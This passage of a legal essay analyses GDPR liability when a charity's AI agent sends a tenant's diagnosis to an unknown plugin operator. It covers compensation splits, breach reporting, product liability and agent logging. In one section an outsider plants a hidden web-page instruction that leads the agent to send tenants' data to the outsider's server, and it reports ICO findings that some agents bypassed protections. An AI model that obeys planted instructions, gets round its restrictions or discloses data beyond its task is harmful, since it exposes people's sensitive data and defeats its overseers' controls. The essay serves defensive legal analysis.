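| Complying with the law | Each controller, and each processor for its own duties | The data subject and the regulator | An infringement, even if nobody was at fault |
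| A fine | Whoever broke the rule | The state | An intentional or negligent infringement |
| Compensation | Any controller or processor responsible for the damage | Maria | An infringement, damage, and a link between them |
| Recovery | The other responsible companies | Whoever paid Maria | Each company's share of the responsibility |

A regulator could order the charity to disconnect the plugin directory without fining the charity. For the most serious infringements, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money would go to Maria. The charity and its suppliers can agree in a contract how to share the cost of compensation, but that contract can't reduce what they owe Maria, who never signed it.

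### Article 82 and an award for Maria K.

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation, whether or not they lost money. A controller is liable if it was involved in the unlawful processing. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can escape liability by proving that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

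If several parties are involved in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, each owes Maria the whole sum. Whoever pays in full can then recover the others' shares. Maria does not have to work out which company did what, and the other companies, rather than Maria, bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt or cannot be traced.

The rule applies only to the "same processing." The plugin's operator took no part in the web search, so it is not liable for any harm the search caused. The following example therefore covers only the referral note.

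Assume that the charity bought its agent as a service from a supplier, and that a court awards Maria €2,000 for distress. That is five times what the General Court awarded Thomas Bindl for the transfer of his IP address, but a diagnosis is far more sensitive. Assume also that the court divides responsibility like this:

- **Charity, 50% (€1,000).** It gave the agent Maria's whole file and set no limits on where bookings could go.
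- **Supplier, 30% (€600).** It connected the agent to a public directory without telling the charity, although a processor must announce new sub-processors in advance.
- **Plugin operator, 20% (€400).** It made the diagnosis a compulsory field when it needed only a name, and so helped decide which data it would receive.

The GDPR has no formula for these percentages, and another court could set quite different ones. Whatever the split, Maria can claim the full €2,000 from any of the three, though what each finally pays depends on what happens after that.

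| What happens | Charity bears | Supplier bears | Operator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity pays Maria and recovers both shares | €1,000 | €600 | €400 |
| The charity pays, but nobody can find the operator | €1,400 | €600 | €0 |
| The same, and a contract caps the supplier's liability to the charity at €250 | €1,750 | €250 | €0 |
| The charity is insolvent, so the supplier pays and recovers the operator's share | €0 | €1,600 | €400 |

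In the second row, national law might divide the missing €400 between the charity and the supplier, as German civil law does for ordinary joint debts. The charity would probably not pursue a foreign company for €400, because the lawyers would cost more. Pursuing the other two becomes worthwhile when the same setting has exposed many people. If 300 tenants each received the same award, the total would be €600,000.

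### Does the charity have to report a breach?

If sending the referral note was a "personal data breach", the charity may have to report it even if nobody brings a claim. Under Article 33, a controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay.

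The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A common example is an employee emailing a file to the wrong address. A charity that knowingly sells its tenant list also breaks the law, but this is not a personal data breach because its security did not fail.

Article 32 requires measures against accidental and unlawful disclosure, so having none is itself a failure of security. The charity could argue that no safeguard failed, because it had allowed the agent to use any tool in the directory, but then only charities with safeguards would ever have breaches to report. A sensible test is whether the charity would have allowed the call if asked beforehand, and it is very unlikely to have agreed to send a diagnosis to a company that nobody could identify.

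On that test, the charity should report the referral note and tell Maria, since an unknown company holds her name, date of birth and diagnosis. It should probably report the search too. The map request may pose too little risk to report, but Article 33 requires the charity to document even breaches it need not report.

The 72 hours start only when the charity becomes aware of the breach, and its caseworker saw only that Maria had an appointment on Thursday. If nobody checks what the agent sends, the charity may not find out for months. That delay would be hard to defend, because Article 32 also calls for controllers to test their security measures regularly. In several of the published tests, agents over-shared in most of their calls, so a charity that does start checking could find something to report every week, which would be much more work than blocking the calls.

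### When an outsider planted the instruction

Suppose the agent read a web page on which somebody had hidden an instruction to send tenants' details to his server. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on responsibility for an outsider's attack in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). In July 2019, the media revealed that attackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from those systems was on the internet. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, VB, claimed about €510 because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The agency replied that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by people who were not its employees.

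The CJEU held that the controller has to prove its security measures were appropriate. A leak does not by itself prove that they were inadequate, because the GDPR requires controllers to manage risks and does not expect them to eliminate every one. If an outsider's attack caused the leak, that alone does not excuse the controller. It is liable if its own failure to comply with the GDPR made the attack possible, unless it proves that this failure did not cause the damage.

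National courts must first identify the risks of a breach, with their likelihood and severity, and then assess whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. A court can't require an expert's report in every case or treat one as conclusive.

The charity would do badly at both stages. OpenAI's developer documentation describes this attack, so the risk was known, and the files contained health data. The charity's agent also broke the Rule of 2, the AEPD's minimum for security, and separating the web search from the files would have cost little. A charity that had separated them and still suffered an attack through a new weakness would have a much better defence, if it could show how the attack worked.

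The attacker is responsible too, but Maria will probably never find him. The supplier's share of the responsibility could grow if it had advertised protection against hidden instructions and that protection had failed. The charity's share may shrink because of the attack, but what it owes Maria stays the same.

Under VB's case, Maria can also rely on fear of future misuse as damage, and the damage doesn't have to reach any level of seriousness. But the national court must check that her fear is well founded in the circumstances. She could easily justify her fear of a thief who has her diagnosis. She would find it harder if the only recipient were a large search company with no apparent interest in her, even though the agent sent the same words.

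### Four ways to divide the responsibility

Article 82 leaves courts to decide how liability is shared. Lawmakers could also change the rules by making the deployer fully liable, dividing responsibility according to who controlled each design choice, holding the supplier liable for unsafe defaults, or requiring tool providers to refuse data they should not receive. A good rule would place liability on someone who could have prevented the disclosure, can pay for it and can prove what happened.

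| Rule | Could they have prevented it? | Can they pay? | Can they prove what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer carries everything | Partly, by limiting the files and tools | A small charity often can't | Only with its own logs or the supplier's |
| Responsibility follows control | Yes, each for its own choices | Depends on the company | Only if all the companies produce their records |
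| The supplier answers for unsafe defaults | Yes, for all its customers at once | More often than a charity | Usually, since it knows its settings and updates |
| The tool provider must refuse | Only after it has received the data | Unknown for an operator nobody can find | It knows what arrived, but not why |

If the deployer alone is liable, Maria knows whom to sue and the charity has a reason to choose its agent carefully. But the charity can't repair the supplier's software, and it may have accepted standard terms under which the supplier pays almost nothing. The supplier would then have little reason to fix a fault that costs only its customers money.

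Dividing responsibility by control is fairer. The charity answers for opening the whole file, the supplier for the directory, and the operator for the compulsory field. This is compatible with the ICO's view that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". But control is hard to prove. If Maria had to show who controlled each setting before anyone paid her, she would need evidence from three companies, one of which she can't find. The rule works much better for dividing the cost among the companies after one of them has paid her.

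Holding suppliers liable for unsafe defaults is attractive because a supplier can protect every customer by changing a default once. But somebody has to decide which defaults are unsafe. If the charity's developer turned off OpenAI's approval requests, the default was safe and the charity should answer for the change. Suppliers might also protect themselves from liability by asking for approval of everything, so the rule would have to require defaults that limit what the agent can send.

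The duty to refuse data suits structured forms. A booking service doesn't need a diagnosis to reserve a slot, so it can leave that field out, and its software can reject a note that contains one. A search company can inspect Maria's query only after the disclosure has happened, and it can't easily tell a tenant's diagnosis from a journalist's search about a politician's illness. To refuse such queries, it would have to examine everyone's searches for signs of disease, which would hardly improve privacy. A duty to delete obviously misdirected data and not reuse it would be more practical.

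No single rule does well on all three criteria, but Article 82 already allows a reasonable combination. Maria can claim full compensation from the charity or another responsible company, and they then divide the cost according to what each controlled. Courts could add a presumption that a supplier bears a large share when its default settings let an agent send health data to services that nobody has checked. The supplier could rebut this by showing that the customer had changed the settings.

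### What the Product Liability Directive leaves out

The EU has adopted something close to supplier liability for software, although not for this kind of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, and treats a company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer.

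The injured person can claim for only three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally.

Maria could therefore have a claim if an agent deletes her family photographs and she suffers a loss, but not if it tells a stranger about her illness. The directive's preamble states that privacy infringements should not by themselves trigger liability, and it distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data. The directive leaves Maria's rights under the GDPR unchanged. She might also have a product claim if the disclosure caused a diagnosed illness such as depression. She would then have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a supplier would surely reply that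 this means physical safety.

The rules on plugins are also narrow. A manufacturer answers for a defective component that it integrated or agreed to have integrated. According to the preamble, making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands does not by itself count as agreement. An agent supplier that offers an open directory of plugins would rely on that sentence, but it will not help if the supplier presents the plugins as part of its own product.

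The directive's rules on evidence could be a model for privacy claims. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. A similar presumption under the GDPR would give suppliers a financial reason to keep their logs.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the EU's product liability directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national laws. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung*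 (2026). People generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone, so Austrian claimants may have to wait for a national law.

### The records that settle a dispute

Every division of responsibility described here depends on someone being able to show what the agent did. The charity therefore needs a record made at the time of the call. Running the agent again won't show what it did, because the language model may write a different query and the provider may have replaced the model since.

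| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The arguments sent | Which data left, and whether the task needed it |
| The recipient's legal name and country | Whom Maria can ask to delete the data, and who might share the cost |
| The purpose of the task | Whether the call stayed within it |
| Who approved the call, and what they saw | Whether a person made the decision or only clicked |
| The versions of the model and the agent | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
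| The permissions and tools at the time | Who had opened the directory or turned off approvals |
| The pages and messages the agent had read | Whether an outsider's instruction caused the call |

No single party holds all of these records by default. The supplier knows when it changed the directory, the charity knows what it told its staff, and the tool provider knows what it received. The charity should make access to the supplier's records a term of their contract, before the two have any reason to blame each other. It shouldn't rely on the model provider's copy, which the provider may delete within weeks.

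The record can also help Maria find out who has received her data. She can't ask a company to correct or delete it if she doesn't know that the company has it. In January 2023, the CJEU ruled that people have a right to know the specific recipients of their data. The case began when a man asked Österreichische Post, Austria's main postal company, who had received his. The company first answered that it offered data to trading partners for marketing, and during the court case it listed categories such as advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. According to the court's press release, *Every person has the right to know* (2023), a controller may name only categories if it can't identify the recipients, or can't do so yet, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

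The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) suggested that companies keep up-to-date records of the personal data they share. A charity without such records might try to rely on the exception by saying that it can't identify the plugin's operator. The exception makes sense for recipients that nobody has chosen yet. It would be strange if it also protected a charity that had already sent the data but hadn't recorded where, especially since the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

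### Logs that contain diagnoses

A complete log of the charity's tool calls would put its tenants' names, addresses and illnesses in one searchable place, which would make the log easier for a thief to use than the original files. Staff could use it to look up people they know, and Maria could ask for a copy of the entries about her. The charity would not really have deleted her diagnosis if it removed it from her file but kept it in the log for ten years.

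One solution is to keep two records. The first describes the call without repeating its contents, and the charity keeps it for as long as somebody could bring a claim. For the referral note, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:14:32Z",
  "data_subject": "tenant 4471",
  "purpose": "arranging a healthcare appointment",
  "requested_by": "caseworker 12",
  "approved_by": null,
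  "agent_version": "casework-agent 1.0",
  "model_version": "example-model-2026-11",
  "tool": "quick_booking",
  "recipient": "unknown",
  "data_types": ["name", "date of birth", "diagnosis"],
  "arguments_fingerprint": "9f2c61...",
  "delete_arguments_on": "2027-01-06"
}
```

The second record holds the exact arguments. The charity encrypts it, stores it separately and lets very few people open it. The charity deletes it after some weeks, unless a complaint or suspected breach gives reason to keep it longer.

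The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the arguments and a secret key. If the plugin's operator later produces a note and says it received that note, the charity can recalculate the code from it and check whether it matches, even though the charity has deleted its own copy. Names and diagnoses are easy to guess, so without the key, anyone holding the log could try likely combinations until one produced the same code.

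Once the arguments are deleted, the charity can show that it sent a diagnosis but not the words around it, which might have mattered to a court. The first record is still personal data, because it shows that tenant 4471 has a diagnosis. The charity would have to restrict access to it and avoid using it for other purposes, such as measuring how fast its caseworkers work.

The most useful values in this entry are "null", which shows that nobody approved the call, and "unknown", which shows that nobody knew who would receive it. Software that can log these values can also stop the call.

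### What Britain is planning

On 8 October 2026 the ICO, the British regulator, opened a call for evidence on agents, asking companies how they handle these problems. The 37-page document also sets out how the ICO interprets existing law. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nothing in the document is binding, but that the answers will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

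Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence under six themes. Several concern the division of responsibility and the records it needs. The ICO wants to know:

- what developers should tell deployers so that they can work out who is controller and who is processor;
- how companies log an agent's identity together with its actions, in records that reveal any later tampering;
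- how summaries and audit trails can show what an agent did and with whose data.

The ICO conceded in the same document that policy alone can't solve many of these problems. It had already said in *Next steps*, the closing chapter of its January report on agents, that it was developing the code and that the code would have implications for agents. Linkomies reports in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* that the code is in the regulator's current work plan. According to a UK Government factsheet, such codes are admissible as evidence, and courts must take them into account where relevant. If the code described what a proper agent log contains, a charity taken to court without one would have to explain why.

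For now, the best indication of the ICO's direction is its November report on online advertising. In it, the ICO wrote that organisations need evidence of a supplier's data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. A housing charity that trusts a "verified" badge in a plugin directory is also relying on a label alone.

The ICO has also made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that in some cases agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, points out that these are only enquiries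 and the ICO has not found anyone in breach. The enquiries also concern agents that got around their restrictions, whereas Maria's agent had hardly any restrictions.

The British government is considering whether to change the law. From 15 July to 9 September it gathered evidence through *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), which asked whether the definitions of controller and processor assign responsibility effectively and will continue to do so. It also asked how organisations define, control and provide evidence of the authority they delegate to agents. The government said the answers would help it decide between further guidance, targeted changes and more fundamental reform. Only Parliament can replace the two definitions, although the ICO can interpret them in its code.
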